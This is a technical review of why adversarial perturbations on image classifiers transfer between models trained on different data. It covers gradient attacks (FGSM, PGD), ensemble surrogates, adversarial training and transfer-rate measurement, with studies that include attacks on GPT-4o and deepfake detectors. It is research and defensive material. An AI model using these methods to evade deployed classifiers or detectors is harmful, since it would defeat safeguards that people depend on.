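# Why adversarial attacks on vision models transfer across training datasets, and why attacks on many models look more meaningful to people

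## What is an adversarial attack, and when does it transfer?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier makes a small, calculated change to an image, called an adversarial perturbation, that causes the classifier to give a wrong answer. For example, the classifier may label an altered photograph of a dog an ostrich, even though a person still sees a dog and often can't tell the photograph from the original. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described such perturbations and reported that one computed for a particular network often fooled other networks too, even some trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer. It is stranger than the original failure because, while any complicated program may have its own flaws, there is no obvious reason why a second network with different starting weights and training images should fail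 on the same altered image.

### From pixels to a loss

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score per class. It computes the scores through layers of arithmetic, using numbers called weights that are adjusted during training.

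A last formula, the softmax, turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 5, 3 and 0 for dog, cat and ship become probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The loss measures how bad the prediction is, and for classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, $L = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

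Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. To do this it uses the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient has 150,528 entries, one per pixel value. The attacker can make the model's answer worse by slightly raising the pixel values whose entries are positive and slightly lowering those whose entries are negative.

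### Computing a perturbation within a budget

The simplest use of this gradient is to move every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its entry. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this one-step method and explained why such tiny changes can do so much. Take a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs although no single input has moved by more than $\varepsilon$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. With equal-sized weights their typical effect is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which for a 224-by-224 colour image is about 388 times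 smaller. (This is why a model can shrug off a good deal of random noise and still fail on a much fainter perturbation.)

Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient changes as the image changes, and one big step overshoots. The standard remedy is projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\big)$$

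Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ brings any pixel value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original back within that limit. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, this version steps in the direction that increases the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with seven steps of size 2 and $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0-to-255 scale. Without the random offset they add at the start, a pixel value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then the projection keeps it there. If the gradient becomes negative along the way, the value starts to decrease.

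This procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but very similar in height. This is good evidence that gradient methods rarely miss a much better attack, although, as the researchers acknowledge, it does not rule out an isolated higher peak.

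The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, usually for each pixel value separately. Papers often write it as a fraction because many programs rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 means eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, or about 3% of the range. With that budget, a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change, and an attack typically changes nearly all of them. Image files store only whole numbers, so a perturbation with fractional pixel values loses some detail when saved. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, therefore recommends saving perturbed images in an ordinary format before testing them.

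The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that the attacker accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, the target class $t$, such as "ostrich". The attacker replaces $y$ with $t$ in the loss and changes the image to decrease the loss instead of increasing it, which raises the model's probability for "ostrich". Targeted attacks are harder because only one label counts as success, while an untargeted attack on a model with 1,000 classes can succeed with any of 999.

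### Surrogates, victims and ensembles

A white-box attack uses the weights and gradients of the model it is meant to fool. Attackers often lack this access. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose weights are available, and then gives the perturbed image to the victim model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) requires that the attacker send the victim no queries while making the perturbation. Attacks that query the victim with trial images and adjust to its outputs are a separate category.

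How often an attack fools the surrogate is a poor guide to how often it fools the victim. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common network, to make untargeted perturbations for 1,000 images in the style of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took ten gradient steps with a budget of 16/255. The perturbed images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. VGG-16, another convolutional network, misclassified 36.5% of them, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different internal design, misclassified only 7.5%. The cruder one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 just 49.2% of the time but fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time, which suggests that a perturbation can fit its surrogate too closely to transfer well.

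An ensemble attack optimises one perturbation against several surrogates together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, who drew ensembles of up to 64 models, write the targeted version as an average loss over $T$ surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_T$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} L(f_i(x'), t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

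The condition on the right is the budget again, so no pixel value of the perturbed image $x'$ may differ from the original $x$ by more than $\varepsilon$. An untargeted attack maximises the average loss on the correct label. The hope is that an attack fitted to many surrogates will work better on the victim, just as a model fitted to many training examples does better on new ones.

Ensemble attacks go back to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which averaged the models' probabilities and then took the logarithm. This order matters because it can make an attack look nearly finished when it has not fooled every model. Suppose two surrogates give the target class probabilities of 99% and 0.01%. The average of their losses is 4.6, which is still high, so the optimisation keeps working on the second model. The loss of their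 averaged probability is only 0.7. This fits the 2016 experiments, in which some perturbed images failed to produce the target class even in models belonging to the ensemble.

Those experiments were nonetheless the first in which target labels transferred in large numbers. With a single surrogate, no other model gave the target class for more than 4% of the images. With four surrogates, the held-out fifth model gave the target class for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which model was held out. The ensemble images were also more heavily distorted (a root-mean-square change of about 30 on the 0-to-255 scale, against 23), which could have explained much of the difference, but the experimenters also tried stronger distortion with single surrogates and found no improvement.

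### Adversarial training

The defender can run the same attack. Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed images with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist such changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had done this with one-step perturbations. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that is now standard, a minimisation over a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

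The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images, averaged over the training data. In practice, the program alternates between the two. It takes a batch of training images, perturbs each one using projected gradient descent, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. It then repeats the process with new perturbations, because the old ones were computed for the previous weights.

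On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, was 45.8% under a twenty-step white-box attack with a budget of 8/255. It was 64.2% under perturbations transferred from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% under those transferred from a copy with ordinary training.

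### Scoring transfer

Published transfer rates answer different questions, depending on what their authors count as a success and which images they count over.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on what counts as success. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, made targeted perturbations on one ImageNet network, DenseNet-121, and tested them on another, VGG-19. With perturbations made by standard projected gradient descent, VGG-19 misclassified 23.1% of the images but assigned the target class to only 0.3% of the same images.

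Papers also differ in the denominator they use for the rate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides by all test images, which is simple but means that an untargeted count includes mistakes the victim would have made anyway. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the rate as the probability that the perturbation fools the victim, given that both models were right at first and that the perturbation fooled the surrogate.

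In a hypothetical case, an attacker makes targeted perturbations for 1,000 images, all of which the surrogate classifies correctly at first. The victim misclassifies 100 of them both before and after the attack, never as the target class. On the other 900, the attack makes the surrogate predict the target class for 600 and leaves its prediction correct for 300. The victim misclassifies 240 of those 600, including 30 as the target class. It also misclassifies 30 of the 300, none as the target class.

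| Images counted | Victim makes any error | Victim gives the target class |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 370 (37.0%) | 30 (3.0%) |
| The 900 that the victim first classified correctly | 270 (30.0%) | 30 (3.3%) |
| The 600 of those on which the attack fooled the surrogate | 240 (40.0%) | 30 (5.0%) |

One experiment therefore yields six valid transfer rates between 3% and 40%. The conditional rate is the best one for testing whether two models share a weakness, because it depends less on the models' accuracy and the attack's strength on the surrogate. But it can be a misleading measure of danger, because an attack that fools the surrogate on only ten images in a thousand, and the victim on nine of those ten, has a conditional rate of 90%.

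A transfer rate should be reported with the perturbation budget, because the rate depends on it. In one test, Liu and colleagues optimised perturbations on twelve networks that match images with captions, then checked whether GPT-4o, a commercial model that describes images in words, mentioned the target object. When the target was "cat", GPT-4o mentioned it in 58% of cases with a budget of 8/255 and in 99% with a budget of 16/255.

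### Two observations to explain

Perturbations computed on one model often fool others, including models trained on different images, though the success rate varies widely. Perturbations optimised against many models at once tend to look like the target class, while those optimised against one ordinary model usually look like noise. Liu and colleagues show this in a series of pictures in which the target object becomes easier to make out as the number of models grows.

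Whether an attack transfers depends on a second model's output, while whether it looks meaningful depends on how people respond to it. These are separate properties, and even a very damaging attack can look meaningless to people. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, a model for which the most damaging perturbation can be calculated exactly. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the pixel range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet a person looking at the pattern would not recognise it as related to 3s or 7s. A perturbation may exploit an error peculiar to one trained model, a weakness that many models share, or a pattern that people also respond to. If it fools a second model, the weakness is not peculiar to the surrogate, but this does not establish whether people respond to the pattern.

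## How often do attacks transfer between models trained on different data?

Researchers use "different data" to mean several things. Some split one collection of images in two and train a model on each part. Others let the two training sets share a measured fraction of their images or classes. A few compare models trained on different kinds of images, such as photographs and chest X-rays. Reported transfer rates range from barely above the victim model's ordinary error rate to well over half. Much of that spread comes from factors other than the data, such as the size of the perturbation and the design of the two models.

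### Separate samples from one source

Szegedy and colleagues ran the earliest test on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images into two halves, then trained two small networks, A and B, on the first half and a third, C, on the second. A and C had the same layer sizes, while B's were different. Each network misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images.

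For each network and test image, the researchers then searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the network misclassify the image. These perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 0.06, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The researchers also tried the same perturbations enlarged to 0.1. The table gives the share of perturbed images that each network misclassified.

| Perturbation | Network A (first half) | Network B (first half, other layer sizes) | Network C (second half) |
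|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on A, size 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Computed on B, size 0.06 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Computed on C, size 0.06 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Computed on A, size 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Computed on B, size 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Computed on C, size 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

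Attacks did not transfer often at the smaller size, where A's perturbations raised C's error rate from 2.1% to 5.9%. At the larger size, they raised it to 43%, while random noise of that size produced an error rate of only 2.7%. This difference shows that the direction of the perturbations harms C, even though C never saw A's training images. Enlarging the perturbations probably matters so much because the search stops as soon as A misclassifies the image. If C's boundary lies slightly further out in the same direction, C still classifies the image correctly until the perturbation is enlarged.

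Sharing training images mattered more here than sharing layer sizes, though not in every comparison. A's enlarged perturbations fooled B on 98% of images and C on 43%, although C had the same layer sizes as A. But B's smaller perturbations had almost equally little effect on A and C. C's enlarged perturbations fooled B (50%) more often than A (27%), even though B differed from C in both data and layer sizes. Each set-up had only one trained network, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

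In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested whether attacks transfer between object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph and name them. They trained one detector on the 2007 release of PASCAL VOC, a benchmark collection of photographs, and another of the same design on a part of the 2012 release that shared no images with the first set. They scored both by mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds and labels objects on a scale from 0 to 100. Perturbations computed on the 2007 detector cut the 2012 detector's score from 56.0 to 25.4. In the reverse direction, the score fell from 58.7 to 30.4.

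Some overlap between the training sets made the attack stronger. When the second detector was trained on both releases, perturbations from the 2007 detector cut its score from 61.1 to 22.2, and perturbations from the second detector cut the 2007 detector's score from 58.7 to 13.1. Shuffling the rows and columns of a perturbation removed nearly all of its effect, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern, not its size.

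Architecture made a far bigger difference than data did. The 2007 detector used a convolutional network called ZFNet. Perturbations computed on it lowered the score of a VGG-16 detector trained on the same photographs only from 69.1 to 66.0. Sharing an architecture helped perturbations transfer even between tasks. Perturbations computed on a VGG-16 network that labels every pixel of an image lowered the VGG-16 detector's score from 68.9 to 56.3.

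The architectures differed more here than in the MNIST experiment, which may explain why the results look like opposites. Networks A and B were similar networks with different layer sizes, while ZFNet and VGG-16 differ considerably in depth and filter size. Xie and colleagues also stopped each attack once the surrogate had failed on every object, so their perturbations, like the smaller ones on MNIST, were barely stronger than needed to fool the surrogate. Detectors of this type usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, so two ZFNet detectors with no detection images in common may have started from the same weights. Their training data would then be less separate than it appears.

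### Partly shared images and classes

An attacker who assembles a training set from public sources will probably have some of the victim's images and some of its classes, without knowing how many. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied both quantities. They trained each model on half of a dataset's classes and chose how many of those classes the surrogate and victim shared. Within the shared classes, they made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images identical. The two models always had the same architecture and the same number of training images. They measured an attack's success by how much it lowered the victim's accuracy on test images from the shared classes, averaged over five runs.

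One would expect attacks to succeed more often as either kind of overlap increases. A correlation of 1 would mean success rises in perfect proportion to overlap, and a negative correlation means it tends to fall.

| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.66 | −0.43 |
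| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which each have 100 classes, sharing images clearly helped the attacker. On CIFAR-10 it seemed to hurt, and Richards and colleagues had no explanation for this. The relationship was also not always linear. On Mini-ImageNet, the attack with half the classes and three quarters of the images shared lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points, more than any neighbouring combination did. Results on the two 100-class datasets varied most between runs when the models shared few classes, which is unsurprising because a test on two randomly chosen classes depends heavily on which two they are.

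A further experiment suggests that mismatched labels caused much of the disorder. If the surrogate has learned two breeds of dog, the easiest way to fool it on a picture of one breed may be to push the picture towards the other, but this is of little use against a victim that never learned the second breed. Richards and colleagues therefore hid a random selection of the surrogate's classes while computing the perturbation, and averaged over 100 such selections at every step. With this change, the number of shared classes hardly affected attack success on CIFAR-100 or Mini-ImageNet, and success rose steadily with the proportion of shared images.

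They also adversarially trained both the surrogate and the victim. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the victim's accuracy under attack by as much as 5.9 percentage points, and the drop grew as the models shared fewer classes. They concluded that adversarial training can fit too closely to the classes and data it has seen. The surrogate's adversarial training could also explain part of the drop, since *Defense That Attacks* later found that adversarially trained surrogates produce more transferable perturbations, both within an architecture and across architectures.

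(The absolute success rates from the overlap experiments don't compare well with others. The budget was 0.3, which is about 77/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or nearly ten times the common 8/255.)

Attacks can transfer even between models that share no classes. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) divided ImageNet's classes between surrogates and victims. A targeted attack then can't aim at the victim's class directly, so the attacker picks a stand-in from the surrogate's classes, such as "train" in the hope that the victim will label the image "large vehicle". With "train" as the stand-in, the stronger of the two attacks tested made six victims misclassify 60.8% of images on average and label 44.8% "large vehicle". With "boat", they misclassified 48.0% but labeled only 6.3% "large vehicle". Aiming at "beetle"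 produced "spider" in 27.8% of cases. The attacks therefore caused errors fairly easily without a shared class, but their chance of causing a particular error depended on finding a good stand-in.

### Different kinds of image

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a generator, a network that turns any image into a perturbed version within the budget, instead of computing a new perturbation for each image. The generator learned to lower a fixed surrogate's score for the original class, relative to the surrogate's score for that class on the unperturbed image. The researchers trained it on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays rather than natural photographs, then applied it to ImageNet photographs.

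The headline success rate of about 99%, with a budget of 10/255, is easy to misread as evidence that attacks transfer between models trained on different data. For example, a generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 changed VGG-19's prediction for 99.0% of photographs. But VGG-16 and VGG-19 have very similar architectures and both learned from ImageNet, so only the generator's training images came from another domain. The same generator's rate was 47.9% against ResNet-152, which also learned from ImageNet but has a different architecture.

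One of their experiments did use a surrogate from another domain, ChexNet, which diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The rates were much lower. A generator trained on X-rays against ChexNet changed ResNet-50's prediction for 22.0% of photographs, while random noise changed it for 18.1%. For VGG-19 the figures were 40.8% and 23.6%. Training the generator on comics instead of X-rays worked better, with rates of 33.7% on ResNet-50 and 48.5% on VGG-19. With a budget of 32/255, the X-ray generator's rate on VGG-19 reached 88.1%, but noise alone reached 61.1%.

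Sharing an architecture gave no visible advantage across such different domains, since the victim with ChexNet's DenseNet-121 architecture was no easier to fool than ResNet-50. Even this test doesn't fully separate the models' training data, because ChexNet's developers started from ImageNet weights before training on X-rays. Naseer and colleagues showed that a perturbation generator can work well on images unlike those it was trained on. Their evidence that surrogates and victims from unrelated domains share weaknesses is weaker. In the X-ray test at the smaller budget, the attack beat noise by 4 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 17 on VGG-19.

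### Varying data and architecture separately

None of these early experiments varied data and architecture independently across many models. Later researchers varied them more systematically, often with the security of deployed systems in mind.

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) built two image collections, one from Bing and one from Google, for each of three tasks. The tasks were telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. Each collection contained 10,000 images after a manual check. The setup resembles that of an attacker who knows the victim's task but has to gather images independently. Across about 13,000 tests, a mismatch in image source, architecture or class balance (the proportion of training images in each class) each made attacks noticeably less successful. Alecci and colleagues removed duplicates within each collection,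 but the Bing and Google collections may still share some images.

A study that borrows their categories calls a test "cross-dataset" when only the attacked images come from a second dataset. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested classifiers that decide whether an image of a face is genuine or manipulated. It reported that projected gradient descent succeeded 89.8% of the time between architectures and 65% to 67% of the time in "cross-dataset" conditions. All the detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, so the lower figures measure how the attack performs on unfamiliar images rather than transfer between training sets. They also include images that the detectors would have misclassified without any attack.

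*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six backbones (the main body of the network), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of manipulation, such as face swapping or fully synthetic faces, and the fifth combined them all. The paper used each detector as a surrogate to attack every other detector, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs per attack, with a budget of 8/255.

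The experimenters used two attacks. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of several methods, and CW-EOT optimises the perturbation to keep working after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. To isolate each factor, they compared pairs of models that shared it with pairs that didn't, holding the other relevant factors fixed. The table gives the increase in the success rate, in percentage points.

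| What surrogate and victim share | Increase under AutoAttack | Increase under CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| The kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| The training set | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| The broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Sharing training data therefore made almost no difference under one attack and a large difference under the other. For comparison, the average success rate over all surrogates was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT, so an increase of 19 points is about as large as the CW-EOT average itself. Any general claim that architecture matters more than data, or the reverse, needs to name the attack. The experimenters suggest that the two attacks exploit different similarities between models, but they didn't measure gradients or internal representations to check. (Why models share weaknesses at all is the subject of the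 next section.)

The experimenters trained each configuration only once, so no two detectors have the same backbone, pretraining and training set but different random starting weights. The study therefore doesn't show how much transfer to expect between two runs of the same configuration, which would be the natural benchmark for the effect of changing the data. It also doesn't show how much the figures in the table would change if someone trained all 60 detectors again. The training images for every manipulation type derived from FaceForensics++, which makes the training sets more alike than independently collected ones would be.

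The large effect of pretraining matters here because many practical vision models start from a publicly available network. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied 352 such models built from 21 pretrained backbones. They fine-tuned each model on one of four datasets, training either all the weights or only new final layers. They ran about 20,000 surrogate-victim comparisons, always between models with the same backbone. Attack success dropped most when one model had all its weights trained and the other only its new final layers. A different fine-tuning dataset caused the second largest drop, and the number of added layers mattered least.

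They also attacked the public backbone directly, without a fine-tuned surrogate, by pushing its internal representation of the perturbed image away from that of the original. This worked better than nearly all the attacks through surrogates. That makes sense for victims with only new final layers, because the attacker already has most of the victim's weights, so the attack is nearly white-box. When the victim's training had adjusted every weight, attacks through surrogates became much weaker, and matching the victim's dataset hardly helped. Two models fine-tuned on entirely different images may therefore be very similar or rather dissimilar, depending on how much of the original backbone each retains.

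*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) instead kept the training data fixed, using nine CIFAR-10 classifiers (five ResNet-18 networks and four vision transformers). Perturbations computed against one ResNet-18 still worked on other models but were less effective across architectures, so training on the same images doesn't guarantee strong transfer.

### Any error or a chosen error

All these rates depend on whether the attacker wants any wrong label or a specific one. In 2016, Liu and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly before the attack. Untargeted perturbations computed on one network made another misclassify between 61% and 95% of the photographs. Targeted perturbations of about the same size made another network rank the target label first at most 4% of the time, as mentioned earlier, and among its top five labels at most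 10% of the time.

To see why, the experimenters examined a flat slice through the space of possible images. The slice passed through one photograph and extended along VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. They recorded the label each network gave at every point. Near the photograph, the regions where the five networks answered correctly had closely matching edges, so a step out of one was usually a step out of the others. Further away, the networks disagreed about which wrong label to give, and even the three closely related ResNets differed. An untargeted attack only has to leave the correct region, but a targeted attack must also reach the region for its chosen label, which may be elsewhere in the victim or much smaller.

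The slice contained between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 labels, depending on the network. This explains why a one-step attack, which can move only along a single line, seldom reaches a chosen label even on its own surrogate. Iterative attacks reached the target on the surrogate every time, so the small number of labels in the slice doesn't by itself explain why their target labels fail to transfer. The finding that networks differ in their wrong labels is more relevant to those attacks.

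Still, when two of the networks both misclassified an image perturbed against VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 12% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. If they chose at random among the 999 wrong labels, they would agree about 0.1% of the time. Computing the perturbation on several networks together exploits this partial agreement much more effectively.

Liu and colleagues ran one test on a model whose training data they didn't know. They sent perturbed images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service with its own training data and list of labels. Most untargeted perturbations caused Clarifai to make errors. Some targeted perturbations, computed on four networks, produced labels close in meaning to the target. For example, Clarifai labelled a photograph of a dogsled perturbed towards "rose hip" as "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". Liu and colleagues judged these matches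 by eye, and nobody outside the company knew how much Clarifai's training images overlapped with ImageNet.

### How far "often" is justified

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that a "relatively large fraction" of perturbed images fooled networks with separate training sets, but its own figures for the smallest perturbations, 5% to 8%, hardly support that phrase. A few years later, the standard description was more cautious. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, says that an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data "relies somewhat on luck". A 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, cited by Arakelyan and colleagues, found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular perturbed image will fool a model the attacker has not seen.

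The deepfake-detector results show how much depends on the choice of surrogate. An attacker who picks one at random can expect the averages given above, 7.2% or 19.5%. If the attacker could try perturbations from many surrogates on each image and needed only one to work, at least one would succeed for 64.5% of images with both attacks available, and for 29.7% with AutoAttack alone. These figures exclude every surrogate with the victim's exact backbone and every surrogate whose training set contained all of the victim's manipulated images, but the remaining surrogates could still share the victim's pretraining. The figures are upper bounds, because an attacker would need some response from the victim to learn which attempt had worked.

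It is fair to say that untargeted attacks often transfer when the perturbation is much larger than needed to fool the surrogate, the surrogate and victim have closely related architectures or the same pretrained starting point, and their training images come from a similar source. The same is true when the attacker can make many attempts. "Often" is too strong when the attacker chooses a single surrogate blindly, uses a perturbation only just large enough to fool it, or attacks a model from an unrelated visual domain. Attacks that aim for a chosen class and are computed on one ordinary surrogate seem to transfer rarely, even when both models learned from the same images.

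## Why do models trained on different data share weaknesses?

Two training sets from the same source contain the same regularities, even if they share no images. Classifiers that learn those regularities will resemble each other, so a perturbation that works against the regularities should fool both. Competing accounts differ on what the regularities are and how much of the observed transfer they explain.

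### A linear illustration

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment. Suppose that every image belongs to one of two classes, with a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and consists of 3,072 numbers, as many as a 32-by-32 colour image has. Each image is

$$x = y\mu + z$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed pattern and $z$ is random noise, independent in every coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1. The average image of one class is therefore $\mu$, and that of the other is $-\mu$. Let the length of $\mu$ (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates) be 2. If $\mu$ is spread evenly, each coordinate is $2/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.036 in size, which is 28 times smaller than the noise. Yet a classifier that knew $\mu$ could label 97.7% of images correctly, because 3,072 faint hints add up.

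A classifier that doesn't know $\mu$ can estimate it by averaging $yx$ over $n$ training images. This gives the weights

$$w = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i z_i$$

The first part is the same for every training set. The second is leftover noise from the particular images in the sample, and its squared length is about $3072/n$. Two classifiers trained on disjoint samples share the first part, while their noise parts are unrelated. The cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is therefore about

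$$\frac{4}{4 + 3072/n}$$

Suppose an attacker perturbs an average image using only the first classifier, moving every coordinate by the same amount in the direction opposite to the sign of that classifier's weight on it. The last two columns of the table give the amount needed to reach each classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes.

| Training images per classifier | Cosine between the two | Accuracy of each | Change per coordinate to reach the first classifier's boundary | Change needed to reach the second's |
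|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 75% | 0.015 | 0.128 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 97% | 0.036 | 0.036 |

With 100 images, most of the first classifier's weakness is specific to it. A tiny change fools it, but the same pattern has to be more than eight times larger to fool the second. With 10,000 images, the two classifiers share almost all of the weakness, and a change of about 0.036, the size of $\mu$'s coordinates, fools both. (Averaging the weights of many classifiers also shrinks the leftover noise, which affects how ensemble attacks look.) The middle row resembles what Szegedy and colleagues found with the two halves of MNIST, where perturbations transferred far better once enlarged.

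The pattern $\mu$ predicts the label, so relying on it is not a mistake for either classifier. The perturbation works on both classifiers because it removes evidence they use.

### Do deep networks behave like this?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed much the same mechanism for real networks. They suggested that networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Because learning generalises, this classifier has similar weights whichever part of the data it learns from, so a perturbation aligned with those weights should work on many networks.

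Goodfellow and colleagues moved images steadily along the one-step attack's direction and found that the network misclassified them over long, unbroken stretches. To cause an error, a change to an image only has to point roughly along the loss gradient and be large enough, so two networks with roughly similar gradients will share many adversarial directions. If adversarial images lay in tiny isolated pockets wherever a network happened to be irregular, it would be a remarkable coincidence for two networks to have pockets in the same places.

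To test the idea, they altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave the images to two shallow models. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear until its final step. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points and is far from linear. When the deep network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure for the deep network and the RBF network was 54.3%. Two models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, but the true baseline is probably higher because some wrong answers are more common than others.

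The linear model agreed most, which is good evidence for the hypothesis. The RBF network's agreement in more than half of cases is harder to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues took it as a sign that RBF networks also have a strong linear component, but it could equally mean that something besides linearity makes models agree. They acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every shared error. The test also compared kinds of model, not training sets. Applying its result to models trained on different data depends on the argument that weights are stable across training sets, which the linear illustration supports only when there are enough images.

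### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, kept the idea that models share what the data teach them but dropped the requirement that the models be linear. They define a feature as any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

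$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is a useful feature that fails the second test. It predicts the label in the data, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. In the linear illustration, the feature that measures how much of $\mu$ an image contains has a correlation of 0.89 with the label. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.05, the correlation falls to about −0.34, so the feature now points to the wrong class.

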